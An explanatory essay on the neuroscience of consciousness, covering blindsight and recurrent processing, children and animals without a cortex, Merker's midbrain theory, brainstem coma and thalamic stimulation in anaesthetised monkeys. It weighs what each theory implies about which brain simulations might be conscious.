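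Most V1 neurons therefore kept responding to an image that the monkey reported not seeing, so their firing can't be sufficient for seeing it. A minority of neurons in the early areas did follow perception. Forti (2024), in *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision*, therefore oversimplifies the rivalry research by saying that activity followed perception in the inferotemporal cortex but not in V1. Brain scans of people have also shown clear changes in V1 during rivalry. These scans may pick up signals arriving in V1 from higher areas as well as V1's own output, so they don't necessarily contradict the monkey recordings.

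### Evidence that V1 contributes

People see flashes, called phosphenes, when surgeons stimulate the back of the cortex. In the primary visual cortex (V1), moving the electrode moves the flash. This shows that activity in V1 can cause an experience, but so can pressing on the eyeball. In both cases, the signals may have to reach another area before the person sees anything.

Interfering with feedback is a better test. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which triggers activity in the cortex with a magnetic pulse from outside the head. A pulse over V5 made people see moving phosphenes. When a weaker pulse over V1 followed within a few hundredths of a second, people often saw no phosphene, or one that did not move. The magnet had already activated V5, so V5 did not need input from V1. The timing suggests that V5's signal had to reach an undisturbed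 V1 before people could see the motion.

At first, GY's case seemed to fit this finding, because stimulating V5 in his damaged hemisphere produced no phosphenes. But Juha Silvanto and colleagues later stimulated V5 in both hemispheres at once, and GY saw phosphenes that extended into his blind side. His remaining V1, in the other hemisphere, may have received the feedback, or higher areas may be able to produce an experience without V1 if they are active enough.

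### From the forward sweep to experience

Victor Lamme built his recurrent processing theory around this return of signals. When an image appears, V1 processes it and passes the results to higher visual areas, which pass their own results onwards. This forward sweep reaches most of the visual system within roughly a tenth of a second. By then, neurons have extracted lines, colours and even categories such as faces. The sweep can also trigger a quick movement, but according to Lamme, the person hasn't yet experienced anything.

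Higher areas then send signals back to lower areas, where neurons adjust their activity in response. The lower areas send the updated signals forward, and the exchange continues. This recurrent processing helps the brain group lines into surfaces and separate an object from its background. Lamme argues that visual experience begins when visual areas exchange signals in this way. In his view, if the exchanges spread to the frontal and parietal cortex, the person can also report the experience and use it in planning, but the experience doesn't depend on that spread.

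Recordings from monkeys fit this sequence. Lamme and colleagues showed them a textured square on a textured background. V1 neurons at first responded the same way to both textures, but about a tenth of a second after the image appeared, those responding to the square fired more strongly. Anaesthesia removed this later difference but not the early response. The difference was also missing when awake monkeys failed to notice the square.

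These experiments link recurrent processing to seeing but do not show that it is sufficient for seeing. Forti objects that the functions Lamme associates with recurrent processing accompany conscious perception but are not themselves conscious. Feedback is common in brains and machines, and a thermostat has a simple form of it. Lamme's theory needs an account of why feedback among visual areas should produce experience when most other feedback does not.

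Blindsight seems to support Lamme's theory because signals can still reach the higher areas in someone without V1, but those areas can't send feedback to V1. However, Phillips cites two patients, GN and FB, who nearly always reported confident sight in the parts of the visual field that their missing V1 would have covered, and who could draw what they saw. Lamme could say that feedback among the higher areas is enough for these patients. V1 would then be important for normal vision but not necessary for conscious sight.

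### What the theory requires of a model

On Lamme's theory, a model in which signals only go forward has no visual experience, however many neurons it contains, so cutting the feedback connections would make a model of the visual areas safe. The same change would help under integrated information theory, because the one-way chains described earlier score zero on integrated information. But the resulting model would be of little use to a scientist studying how the areas interact, because the cut would remove that interaction.

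A model of several visual areas with working connections in both directions is much harder to judge safe. Lamme's theory doesn't require a frontal cortex, a body or any ability to report. To meet the theory's conditions for consciousness, the model might need to reproduce the way feedback changes the lower areas' responses, since connections that have no effect wouldn't produce an exchange between areas. But Lamme doesn't specify how long the exchange must last, so a modeller can't assume that a brief one is safe.

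A model of V1 alone has no higher area to supply feedback. A programmer could play it feedback recorded from a real brain, but the recording would not change in response to the model's activity. But neurons within V1 also excite and inhibit one another, and Lamme sometimes counts these sideways connections as recurrent processing. His theory therefore gives some reason to think a V1 model would be safe, but does not guarantee it.

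### Is blindsight weak conscious vision?

All of this assumes that people with blindsight are right when they say they see nothing. Phillips thinks they have a weak and unusual kind of conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, a standard model of judgement under uncertainty. Neurons are noisy, so even a blank screen produces some sensory signal, and a flash raises the average signal. People say they saw a flash only when the signal exceeds a criterion, and a cautious person sets the criterion high.

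A single weak signal could make someone look almost blind in one test and sighted in another. Suppose a flash raises the average signal by two standard deviations of the noise. Someone who used the neutral criterion, at 1, halfway between the averages with and without a flash, would report 84% of flashes. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey estimated that GY's criterion in a yes/no test was about 1.87 above neutral. At 2.87, he would report only 19% of flashes. In a forced choice, he could pick the interval with the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals would average 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so he would be right 92% of the time.

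If Phillips is right, patients should report more awareness when the question changes, and GY did. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked him to press a button whenever he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it for lights on his blind side. But when they asked him to press it whenever he was aware of something, he responded across much of that side.

Offering more than two answers can have a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found typical blindsight in a patient, GR, until they let her rate her experience on a four-point scale. She then tended to report vague experience when she answered correctly. GR may have had some V1 left, but Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, studied a patient, SL, whose left V1 was completely destroyed. On the longer scale, SL reported "weak experience" in some trials that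 she would otherwise have classed as guesses. She did no better than chance when she reported no experience.

Phillips also suggests that people with blindsight experience a place as different from its surroundings without seeing any shape or colour there. GY compared seeing a moving object to seeing a black shadow on a black background. He could tell red from blue in 92% of trials, but his score fell to 48% if he opened his eyes after the colour had appeared. He was probably detecting how strongly something stood out when it appeared, rather than its colour.

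### The replies to Phillips

Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. They doubt that this awareness explains what the patients can do, because experiencing only that something is there wouldn't help someone tell which of two features it has. They also interpret SL's results differently. Since she performed at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported awareness in more than half the trials, they suggest that her reports may have had little to do with the features she was judging.

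Tiredness or general caution also can't easily explain GY's results on the matched test, since he answered for both sides of his visual field in the same experiment. Phillips can reply that GY had a different kind of experience on each side and was cautious only about the strange kind. Michel and Lau consider this ad hoc unless Phillips can identify some other difference in what the two experiences allow GY to do.

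Static images are the hardest case for Phillips to explain. Signal detection theory predicts how well someone will do in a forced choice from how well they distinguish flashes from blanks in a yes/no test. GY's results matched the prediction for moving images, but his forced-choice results for static images were better than predicted. A fixed high criterion can't explain this. Phillips proposes that GY's criterion wavered, perhaps because he never uses his blind side to look at still objects in daily life. Michel and Lau reply that it may waver because he has no experience of those objects to guide it.

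They also question whether a criterion always reflects a choice about what to say. The brain may have its own perceptual criterion, below which a signal produces no experience. Changing the activity of V1 neurons in mice made the mice more or less ready to respond, with little effect on how well they could distinguish the stimuli. A perceptual criterion would allow GY's signal to guide his guesses without his seeing anything. But the same yes and no answers could come from a high perceptual criterion or a high reporting criterion, and these data alone can't distinguish the two.

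Phillips has the better explanation for moving images, where even his critics accept some awareness. The case for unconscious vision is stronger for faint, static images. For someone assessing a model, the agreement about motion may matter more than the remaining dispute. If people can experience motion without the corresponding part of V1, leaving V1 out of a model of the visual areas is not a reliable safeguard. These patients still have much of the rest of their cortex, and GY's brain had decades to reorganise, so their cases don't show that the higher visual areas would be enough for experience by themselves.

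### Blindsight and the midbrain

Blindsight also bears on whether behaviour is good evidence of experience without a cortex. In Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, Michel uses it to argue that an organism can respond to something without being conscious of it. He thinks most behaviour results from unconscious processes, and that even seeing a dim light requires something like a cortex. On this view, the smiles and other reactions of children born without a cortex are weak evidence that they feel anything.

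The most striking human example is TN, who lost V1 in both hemispheres and could still walk down a corridor around obstacles. If he did so without any visual experience, fairly complex behaviour doesn't require it. If Phillips is right, TN may have had some faint experience of the obstacles, and Michel loses his best examples of people making deliberate choices about things they don't experience. Phillips confines his argument to such choices, so reflexes, such as the narrowing of the pupils in bright light, could still be unconscious even if blindsight is not.

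Even if blindsight is conscious, the experience may not arise in the midbrain. The routes around V1 lead to higher visual areas, so GY's experience of motion might arise in V5. If blindsight is unconscious, that shows only that some visual processing is unconscious in a person who still has most of a cortex, and the midbrain could still support a more basic kind of experience. Mark Solms thinks researchers should study feelings instead of vision, because he regards feelings as conscious by nature. Michel told Scientific American that he might change his mind if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it when researchers stimulated the structures beneath the cortex.

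## Children and animals without a cerebral cortex

Some children born with almost no cerebral cortex still smile and cry. If experience requires a cortex, these children have no experiences. If the midbrain can support experience by itself, they may feel pleasure and distress, and a faithful model of the midbrain might too.

### What hydranencephaly leaves of the brain

Most of these children have hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills the space where the cerebral hemispheres would normally be. It affects about 1 in 5,000 continuing pregnancies, according to *Hydranencephaly* (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014), and most affected children die before birth. *Unveiling what is absent within*, a case report for anaesthetists, gives a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 births.

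The most likely cause is that the internal carotid arteries, which supply most of the hemispheres, become blocked in the womb. The brainstem, cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia (deep structures that help select actions) usually survive. Small pieces of cortex often do too. Pavone and colleagues cite a review that lists 22 cases with such remnants. In 19 of them, the remnant included part of the occipital lobe, which belongs to the posterior hot zone.

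Babies with hydranencephaly can look healthy at first, because they suck, swallow and move their limbs. Most later develop stiff limbs, seizures and poor vision, and many die within months, though some live for decades with good care. Doctors can confuse the condition with severe hydrocephalus, in which fluid squashes the cortex without destroying it. The two have very different outlooks. In one comparison, five infants with hydrocephalus improved after surgeons drained the fluid, and five with hydranencephaly did not. A child with misdiagnosed hydrocephalus also can't provide evidence about life without a cortex.

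### What doctors, a visitor and parents observed

Doctors have routinely classed children with hydranencephaly as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. In 1999, Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne challenged this with reports on four children whose caregivers had bonded with them and given them a fairly normal upbringing. According to *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023), the children played with toys and could tell them apart, had musical preferences, and became anxious around strangers. They also showed some understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. Their neurologists had been certain that they would remain vegetative. Shewmon and his colleagues argued that such a prognosis can be self-fulfilling, because children believed to be unaware get little of the attention they need to develop.

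Four children are a small sample, and all four had some remaining cortex. Merker added his own observations in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). He joined an internet support group for parents and caregivers in 2003, read more than 26,000 of their messages and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, including visits to Disney World, and recorded four hours of video of the children, who were between ten months and five years old.

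Merker saw the children smile, laugh, fuss and cry in response to what was happening around them. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on favourite toys, and looked pleased when it worked. But Merker had no comparison group, and he chose which messages to keep. Families who joined the families' group were also more likely to have children who had survived and who seemed responsive.

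Aleman and Merker later surveyed more than 100 caregivers. According to Coppola, 91% said that the child recognised family members, and 91% said that the child did not show where on the body a pain was. Caregivers may mistake a reflex for recognition, but wishful thinking doesn't easily explain their answers about pain, because most people would expect a child who feels pain to show where it is. The children may feel pain but need a cortex to locate it, or they may cry without feeling anything.

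Older medical diagnoses are weak evidence against experience. Coppola describes a 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly whose face showed joy when she heard music. Her doctor still classed her as vegetative, reasoning that nobody can be conscious without cerebral hemispheres. Such a diagnosis assumes that the cortex is necessary for consciousness, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

### Could the remaining cortex be responsible?

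Someone who favours the hot zone can attribute the children's responses to the surviving occipital tissue, but Merker replies that such tissue is often scarred or disconnected from the thalamus. He adds that occipital cortex, which handles vision, often survives in these children, while auditory cortex rarely does. If the remnants produced the responses, the children should see better than they hear, but most of them hear well and see poorly. The brainstem's auditory pathway is intact, whereas the blocked arteries often damage the optic nerves.

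This is a good reply about the children's responses to sound. It doesn't rule out that a working remnant of occipital cortex produces some experience of its own, but a smile at a familiar voice wouldn't be evidence of that experience.

Children with no cortex at all would be better evidence. Coppola identifies one in Pavone and colleagues' paper, a three-year-old girl whose brain scan showed no remaining hemispheres. Clinicians who had seen her told Coppola that she was not vegetative. By 2019 she recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played with her mother in a way that seemed partly intentional. These details come from private messages to Coppola. The published paper describes severe delay, stiff limbs and seizures that drugs did not control, but not her emotions. A scan can also miss a small remnant of cortex.

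In 1926, the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a more extreme case, a girl whom he filmed smiling and whose brain he examined after she died. According to Merker, she had no neural tissue above the thalamus, and her thalamus did not work. Her case is the most important one for the claim that the brainstem is enough for consciousness, because other children with hydranencephaly usually have a thalamus, but it is a single case from a century ago.

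### Rats, cats and monkeys

The children might also behave as they do because their brains rewired. A brainstem that develops without a cortex may take over functions the cortex would otherwise perform, including producing experience. Animal experiments can test this, because surgeons can remove the cortex from newborn animals, whose brains are still developing, or from older ones, whose brains have long relied on it.

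| Animal | After removal in infancy | After removal later in life |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | Grow up to mate and raise pups, with some deficits | Keep a similar range of behaviour, but care for pups less well |
| Cats | Seem normal for the first month; later orient by sight and touch and solve a visual choice in a maze | Still show fear and anger, but see worse than cats operated on in infancy |
| Monkeys | Two cried out at pain and startled, but did not live long | Most recovered little; a few sat up, walked and responded to sound or touch |

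Merker writes that a casual observer would notice nothing obviously wrong with a rat in an ordinary cage once it had recovered from losing its cortex. Rats without a cortex climb, swim, groom and defend themselves, and they do as well as intact rats on some tests of learning. But they are clumsier at skilled movements, hoard less and fail more difficult learning tasks. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found only minor differences between the way these rats play and normal play.

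Animals that lost their cortex as adults still seemed afraid or angry, explored a great deal and in some cases sought human company. In most of the reports Coppola reviews, however, the animals no longer showed joy. If their behaviour reflects what they feel, losing the cortex may take away pleasure but not distress.

The monkey experiments are the most relevant to humans but provide the weakest evidence. In 1914, Karplus and Kreidl reported on seven monkeys that had survived for more than a day after surgeons removed first one hemisphere and later the other. Those with a reported age were about a year old. Only one recovered substantially. Another fed, walked, scratched itself and startled at another monkey's call, but died of dysentery after 26 days. Autopsies sometimes found remnants of cortex, and Karplus and Kreidl declined to draw conclusions because the animals had not fully recovered.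 Travis and Woolsey later removed the whole neocortex from two adult macaques in stages. One was blind but could stand up and walk by itself.

Rewiring therefore can't explain everything, at least in rats and cats. It may matter more in primates, which rely more on the cortex. A modeller would normally copy the midbrain of an animal that grew up with a cortex, so if the children's experiences depend on unusual rewiring, the model would lack that rewiring.

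The online essay *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* notes that writers have cited these rats to support both wide and narrow views of which animals are conscious. If a decorticate rat's purposeful behaviour shows that it is conscious, then a cortex isn't necessary for consciousness, and many animals without one may also be conscious. But the same behaviour might show how much an animal can do unconsciously, in which case even an intact rat's behaviour is weaker evidence of experience than it seems.

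### Merker's account of how the midbrain chooses

Merker's explanation for why an animal without a cortex still behaves coherently starts from the fact that animals have many needs but can usually act on only one at a time. To choose well, an animal has to decide which need is most urgent, which object to pursue and which movement to make, and each decision affects the others. For example, a thirsty deer might do better to drink from a small puddle in front of it than to turn round and run to a larger pool. Merker calls this dependence between targets, actions and needs the selection triangle. He argues that a brain can choose more efficiently if it brings all three into a common space where they can influence one another directly.

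He places this space at the top of the brainstem:

- **Targets.** The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, contains layered maps of what the senses detect, so a sound and a flash from the same direction line up.
- **Actions.** The substantia nigra, also in the midbrain, passes signals about possible actions from the basal ganglia to the middle layers of the colliculus.
- **Needs.** The hypothalamus, just in front of the midbrain, regulates drives such as hunger, sex and defence. It influences the deeper layers of the colliculus directly and through the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain involved in emotion and pain.

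Merker suggests that the zona incerta, a small region that lies beneath the thalamus and connects to about 50 other structures, helps settle the competition. He calls part of this speculative.

In his view, the common space is a simulation of a body moving through a world, with a single point of view just behind the eyes and feelings that reflect the body's needs. He claims that to be conscious is to inhabit this simulation. Breathing is one of his examples. We rarely notice it while our blood gases stay within normal limits, but when something blocks the airway, we suddenly have to find a target and act, and a feeling of suffocation forces itself into consciousness.

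The cortex supplies this system with much richer information but, Merker argues, doesn't replace it. The nerve cells that move the muscles all lie at or below the midbrain, so anything the cortex contributes to behaviour has to pass through a narrow stretch of the brainstem. He thinks this bottleneck turns the cortex's many simultaneous processes into one act at a time.

Merker based his account on the work of Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who in 1954 summarised 750 brain operations. Their patients stayed conscious and talked while the surgeons removed large pieces of cortex. Penfield and Jasper concluded that a system in the upper brainstem integrates the activity of the whole brain. But they denied that this system works independently of the cortex, so Merker goes well beyond them when he says that it can sustain experience without a cortex.

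The selection triangle plausibly explains the animals' behaviour. It's less clear why choosing between targets, actions and needs should feel like anything, since an engineer could build a robot that combined all three. Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, agrees with Merker that consciousness need not depend on a cortex as such, but thinks that complex interactions like those between thalamus and cortex were central to its appearance. On that view, Merker describes a good decision-making system but leaves out what makes it conscious.

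### How Panksepp and Solms differ

Panksepp held that circuits beneath the cortex produce basic feelings such as hunger, pain, lust and the urge to play, from which an animal can tell how well it is meeting its survival needs. In support of this view, stimulating the hypothalamus with electrodes has produced complex negative emotions in people, and stimulating the nucleus accumbens, another deep structure, has produced extreme pleasure. Proponents of cortical theories reply that the current's effects may spread up to the cortex and produce the feeling there.

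In Merker's theory, feelings influence a choice within a simulated world. Panksepp's view seems to require less, because a raw feeling could exist without a detailed map of the surroundings.

Mark Solms also starts with feelings but gives them a more general function. An organism with many needs has to keep changing its priorities, and he thinks feelings let it do so when instinct provides no ready answer. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he connects consciousness to a theory that living things survive by avoiding states that would be surprising for their kind, such as a dangerously low body temperature. Discomfort would then signal that the organism is moving towards such a state.

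In *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits*, Solms and Panksepp argue against the view that the self depends on the cortex. They describe a patient who had lost the insula on both sides of the brain, a region of cortex that is essential to feeling according to one theory. When Antonio Damasio asked what the patient would say if told that their mind was someone else's, the patient asked when the brain transplant had taken place. Solms and Panksepp acknowledge that this counts only against the theory about the insula, since the patient still had much of the rest of the cortex. To show that the self does not depend on the cortex at all, they need the evidence from animals and children without one. Solms has spent time with such children himself, but he also quotes Merker's observations at length, so his agreement with Merker is not entirely independent evidence.

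### Could the behaviour occur without experience?

A smile does not prove that a child feels happy. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) treats an emotion as a loosely linked set of changes in the body, expression, thought, action and feeling. Some of these changes can occur without the others, so a brainstem might produce the expression and the movement without the feeling. Michel's argument from blindsight raises the same doubt.

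Solms told Scientific American that the evidence that these children feel things is the same as the evidence that a dog or cat does. Michel can reject the comparison, since he attributes consciousness to dogs and cats partly because their brains are organised like ours. The disagreement is therefore about whether behaviour is enough evidence of consciousness when the anatomy is so different.

Merker gives more weight to the children's absence seizures, in which a person briefly stares and stops responding. Parents recognise when a child has "gone" and when they are back. In other people such seizures interrupt consciousness, so Merker argues that these children must have some consciousness to interrupt. Comparing two states of the same child gives the argument some force, but the parents can see only that the child has stopped responding, which can also happen in an unconscious system.

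*Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), another commentary on Merker's paper, objects that nothing the children or the rats do seems to require self-reflection. Merker would agree, but he is asking whether they have any experience at all, and pain does not require a thought about being in pain. A philosopher named Smith cites the children's different reactions to a caregiver and a stranger as evidence that they have experiences but lack the usual ability to use them in thought. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, other researchers have paid this argument little or no attention. It deserves more because, if Smith is right, the global workspace theory is wrong that experience depends on information being available to the whole brain.

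### Patients whose cortex no longer works

Adults who lose the use of their cortex are the most serious problem for the midbrain account. Boly and colleagues emphasise that patients with widespread damage to the cortex and thalamus can be vegetative even when their brainstem is active. The usual interpretation, described by Berlucchi and Marzi (2019) in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, is that the brainstem supplies arousal and the cortex supplies the contents of experience. If the midbrain were enough for consciousness, these patients should at least laugh, cry and turn towards people, as the children do.

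Merker replies that damage to the cortex also disrupts the brainstem. In experiments by James Sprague, cats that had lost the visual areas of one hemisphere stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their visual field. When he then damaged the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, the cats could again turn towards things they had ignored. Losing the cortex had left the colliculus on the same side under too much inhibition, and the second injury partly corrected the imbalance. The cats still couldn't tell visual patterns apart. A vegetative patient's midbrain might likewise be active but unable to function normally.

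Coppola adds that doctors have little evidence of what happens when an adult loses only the cortex. Diseases that destroy the whole cortex usually involve poisoning or a failure of metabolism, which can also injure deeper structures. Some patients whom doctors classed as vegetative have also turned out to be conscious. During brain scans, they followed instructions by changing their brain activity.

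These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. If Merker can explain every unresponsive patient by a hidden fault in the brainstem, such patients can never count against his theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure how well the patients' midbrains work and look for the fault he predicts. Even the possibility that he is right is worrying for a modeller, because a simulated midbrain would not undergo the shock of losing its cortex unless someone programmed that in. It might therefore resemble the responsive rats more than the unresponsive patients.

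### Coppola's case for the subcortex

Coppola's review considers the children and animals alongside other evidence. Brain scans show that activity in the cortex, the subcortex and the cerebellum changes with consciousness, so scans alone can't show which of them produces it. Stimulating or damaging almost any part of the brain can alter experience. But the most extreme effects of stimulation come from the subcortex, and only damage to the brain's oldest regions seems to abolish experience completely.

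Someone who thinks the brainstem merely enables consciousness would also expect much of this. Coppola recognises this and looks at children and animals without a cortex to decide between the two explanations. He tentatively concludes that the subcortex, together with the body and its surroundings, is sufficient for behaviour that suggests basic experience. He is right to be cautious, because although his evidence for the behaviour is strong in rats and cats and fairly good in children, he has to assume that such behaviour is a reliable sign of experience.

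He also thinks the effects of missing a brain structure can depend on when it was lost. One eight-year-old born with almost no frontal lobes had fairly normal emotions, language and memory, while adults who lose frontal tissue can change dramatically. A brain may come to depend on a structure it has always had, even if it could have developed to manage without it.

### An experiment with ultrasound

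A new technique, transcranial focused ultrasound, may provide more direct evidence. It sends sound waves through the skull to change activity in a small area deep in the brain. Michel and the neurophysiologist Daniel Freeman, who disagree about where consciousness arises, have written a paper together proposing it as a way to study the problem. Researchers could use it to stimulate the subcortex of someone who no longer feels pain because of damage to the cortex, a test that Michel has said might change his mind.

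If the pain returned, the result would be impressive, but it might not settle the matter. A patient who could report the pain would still have plenty of working cortex, and the stimulation might produce the pain by activating it. Researchers would need to record from the cortex during the stimulation and show that its activity could not explain the pain. If the pain did not return, midbrain theorists could reply that the ultrasound had hit the wrong target or changed its activity in the wrong way.

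### Bodies and models without a cortex

At least one biotech start-up reportedly hopes to grow human clones without a conscious brain, as spare bodies for "body transplants". According to Scientific American, the clones would certainly lack a cortex, but it is unclear how much of the rest of the brain they would have. The plan depends on the assumption that a body without a cortex feels nothing. If the clones had a working brainstem to keep them breathing, they might have the structures that midbrain theorists consider sufficient for pain.

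Merker reports that parents of children with hydranencephaly often surprise medical staff by asking for pain relief before an invasive procedure. Withholding it could be cruel if the child can feel pain, while giving it unnecessarily would do little harm. No such simple precaution would make the cloning plan acceptable, because the plan's whole justification is that there is nobody to harm.

If a cortical or thalamocortical account is right, a rule that allowed any brain model without a cortex would protect against building a conscious one. The rule would also have to exclude substitutes for the cortex, such as a bird's pallium or code that performs the same functions.

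But the rule would give no protection if Merker, Panksepp or Solms is right. It would permit a complete model of the upper brainstem that controlled a simulated body and had needs to satisfy, which is close to Merker's description of a conscious system. It might even encourage people to build one, since they could avoid scrutiny by leaving out the cortex.

Smaller models without a cortex are easier to defend. A simulation of the superior colliculus alone, built to study eye movements, would have targets but no needs, so it would not be enough for consciousness on Merker's account. It would also lack the emotional circuits that matter in Panksepp's. The hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey are more worrying, because they supply the needs in Merker's account and produce much of the emotion in Panksepp's. Leaving them out as well as the cortex would make a model considerably safer, provided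 the programmer did not reintroduce needs in another form, such as a hunger signal that the model had to keep low.

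## Coma, anaesthesia and stimulation of the thalamus

A stroke in a small part of the upper brainstem can put someone into a coma without harming the cortex. Midbrain theorists, who think the upper brainstem is part of experience, and cortical theorists, who think it only makes experience possible, would both expect this. The thalamus, which connects the brainstem to the cortex, might also play either role. Researchers have roused monkeys from anaesthesia by stimulating the thalamus, and have recorded its activity while people looked for faint images, but neither kind of experiment shows by itself which role it plays.

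### Which brainstem injuries cause coma

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, examined the brain scans of 47 people who had had brainstem strokes. Nine had fallen into a coma. The two groups differed in damage to the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem. Of the 38 patients without coma, 29 had no damage there and nine had a very small injury on one side. In seven of the nine comatose patients, the stroke had damaged both sides of the tegmentum.

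Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. They found that injury to a small area towards the back and side of the upper pons was associated with coma. According to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*, ten of the 12 coma-causing injuries affected this area, compared with one of the 24 others.

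Damage elsewhere in the pons can leave a person fully conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs. This condition, called locked-in syndrome, occurs when an injury cuts the pathways that carry commands to the muscles. Some people with it can communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down.

Nobody yet knows which neurons in the critical area are needed for wakefulness. Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022), in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, call this region the only place in the nervous system where a single small injury can cause coma. One candidate is the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of neurons. But researchers studying taste and breathing have often destroyed it on both sides of animals' brains, and none reported a coma. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, a 2025 review, suggests this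 may be because coma results from combined damage to several parts of an arousal network.

In healthy people, Fischer and colleagues also found two cortical areas whose activity rises and falls with that of the critical site. One is in the front of the insula and the other is in the anterior cingulate cortex. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the activity of these two areas was no longer closely linked.

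We can't conclude that experience resides in those two areas, because the patient who joked to Damasio about a brain transplant had lost the insula on both sides. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compares 16 cortical injuries that caused a prolonged loss of consciousness, 91 that caused a brief one and 64 that caused none. No single location in the cortex separated the groups. The injuries most likely to cause unconsciousness were in areas that are usually less active when the back of the brainstem is more active. These areas were widespread but slightly more common towards the back of the brain, which only weakly supports the hot zone account.

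### Why coma fits both roles for the brainstem

Both camps expect damage to the critical area to cause a coma, so counting more strokes can't show which of them is right about the brainstem.

In four of Parvizi and Damasio's nine comatose patients, the damage to the tegmentum was confined to the pons, so the midbrain was intact. This is awkward for the midbrain account, because if the midbrain were enough for experience, these patients should have had some. Midbrain theorists can reply that the midbrain needs the pons to keep it active. They would then be treating the pons as enabling experience, which is how their opponents treat the whole brainstem.

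A better test would be to destroy the brainstem's arousal areas, wake the cortex in another way and see whether experience returns. Animal experiments have done part of this. When Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrain of cats, their cortex showed the large, slow waves of sleep. In later studies, some animals with such cuts regained waking rhythms in the cortex over the following month. Other researchers stimulated the basal forebrain, a group of nuclei in front of the hypothalamus, and restored a waking pattern in the cortex of cats that were still comatose.

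These experiments show that the brainstem's arousal drive has substitutes. They don't show whether the cats had any experiences, because the cut also separated the cortex from most of the nerves that control the body, so the cats couldn't have behaved like conscious animals even if they were conscious.

Berlucchi and Marzi object to the idea that the brainstem is merely an "energizer". The brain has several arousal systems that use different chemical messengers, and their balance changes with an animal's emotions and motives. These systems may therefore influence what an experience is like as well as whether it occurs. Sattin, Leonardi and Picozzi (2019), in *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem*, go further and speculate that the brainstem may start experience independently of the cortex.

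Berlucchi and Marzi's objection matters to a modeller who replaces the brainstem with a constant background signal, which would leave out the changes that accompany fear or hunger. Without those changes, the model's experience might be flatter, but creating it would still break a rule against producing any experience.

### Rousing anaesthetised monkeys

The central lateral nucleus, deep inside the thalamus, receives signals from the reticular activating system in the brainstem and exchanges signals with the deep layers of the frontal and parietal cortex. It is one of the intralaminar nuclei, which many researchers suspect have a special role in consciousness. The thalamus also contains relay nuclei, such as the lateral geniculate nucleus.

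For *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (2020), Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues implanted electrodes in the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus and in one frontal and one parietal area of cortex in two macaques. They recorded from 845 neurons while the monkeys were awake, asleep or under one of two anaesthetics. During both sleep and anaesthesia, neurons in the central lateral nucleus and in the deep layers of the cortex fired less than during wakefulness. Neurons in the upper and middle layers showed no such change.

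The team then kept the monkeys under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours before stimulating the thalamus. Across 261 periods of stimulation, the monkeys showed more signs of arousal than before or afterwards. During the most effective periods, they opened their eyes, blinked, reached out and pulled away when someone pinched a toe. They were still under the anaesthetic, and their behaviour changed only while the current was on.

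Stimulation worked best near the centre of the central lateral nucleus, and even there only 50 pulses per second reliably roused the animals. Some neurons in the nucleus naturally fire at about that rate. The researchers counted 55 of the stimulations at this frequency as effective and 171 as ineffective. So many were ineffective partly because the researchers had tried many positions.

Anaesthesia had made slow rhythms more synchronised across the cortex and faster rhythms less synchronised. The effective stimulations also partly reversed this, both between the layers of each area and between the two areas. Signals from the deep layers of the frontal area to the upper layers of the parietal area recovered in one range of frequencies. This looks like the return of feedback, which several theories require for experience. The deep layers of the parietal area, which belongs to the hot zone,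 also became more active.

### Replications and objections

Other teams have since found similar effects in macaques. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021) recorded from the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex during anaesthesia. Slow waves of about one cycle per second became dominant, and stimulating the thalamus reversed this and roused the monkeys.

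Tasserie and colleagues looked for signs of arousal and also tested how the monkeys' brains responded to sounds. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review from August 2026, stimulating the central thalamus restored the brain's response to breaks in a longer pattern of sounds. Workspace theorists regard this response as a sign of conscious processing. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus, which is nearer the side, didn't rouse the animals. But *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the team never ran the sound test while stimulating this second site. The comparison shows that stimulating the central thalamus is better at rousing a monkey, but not that it is better at restoring awareness.

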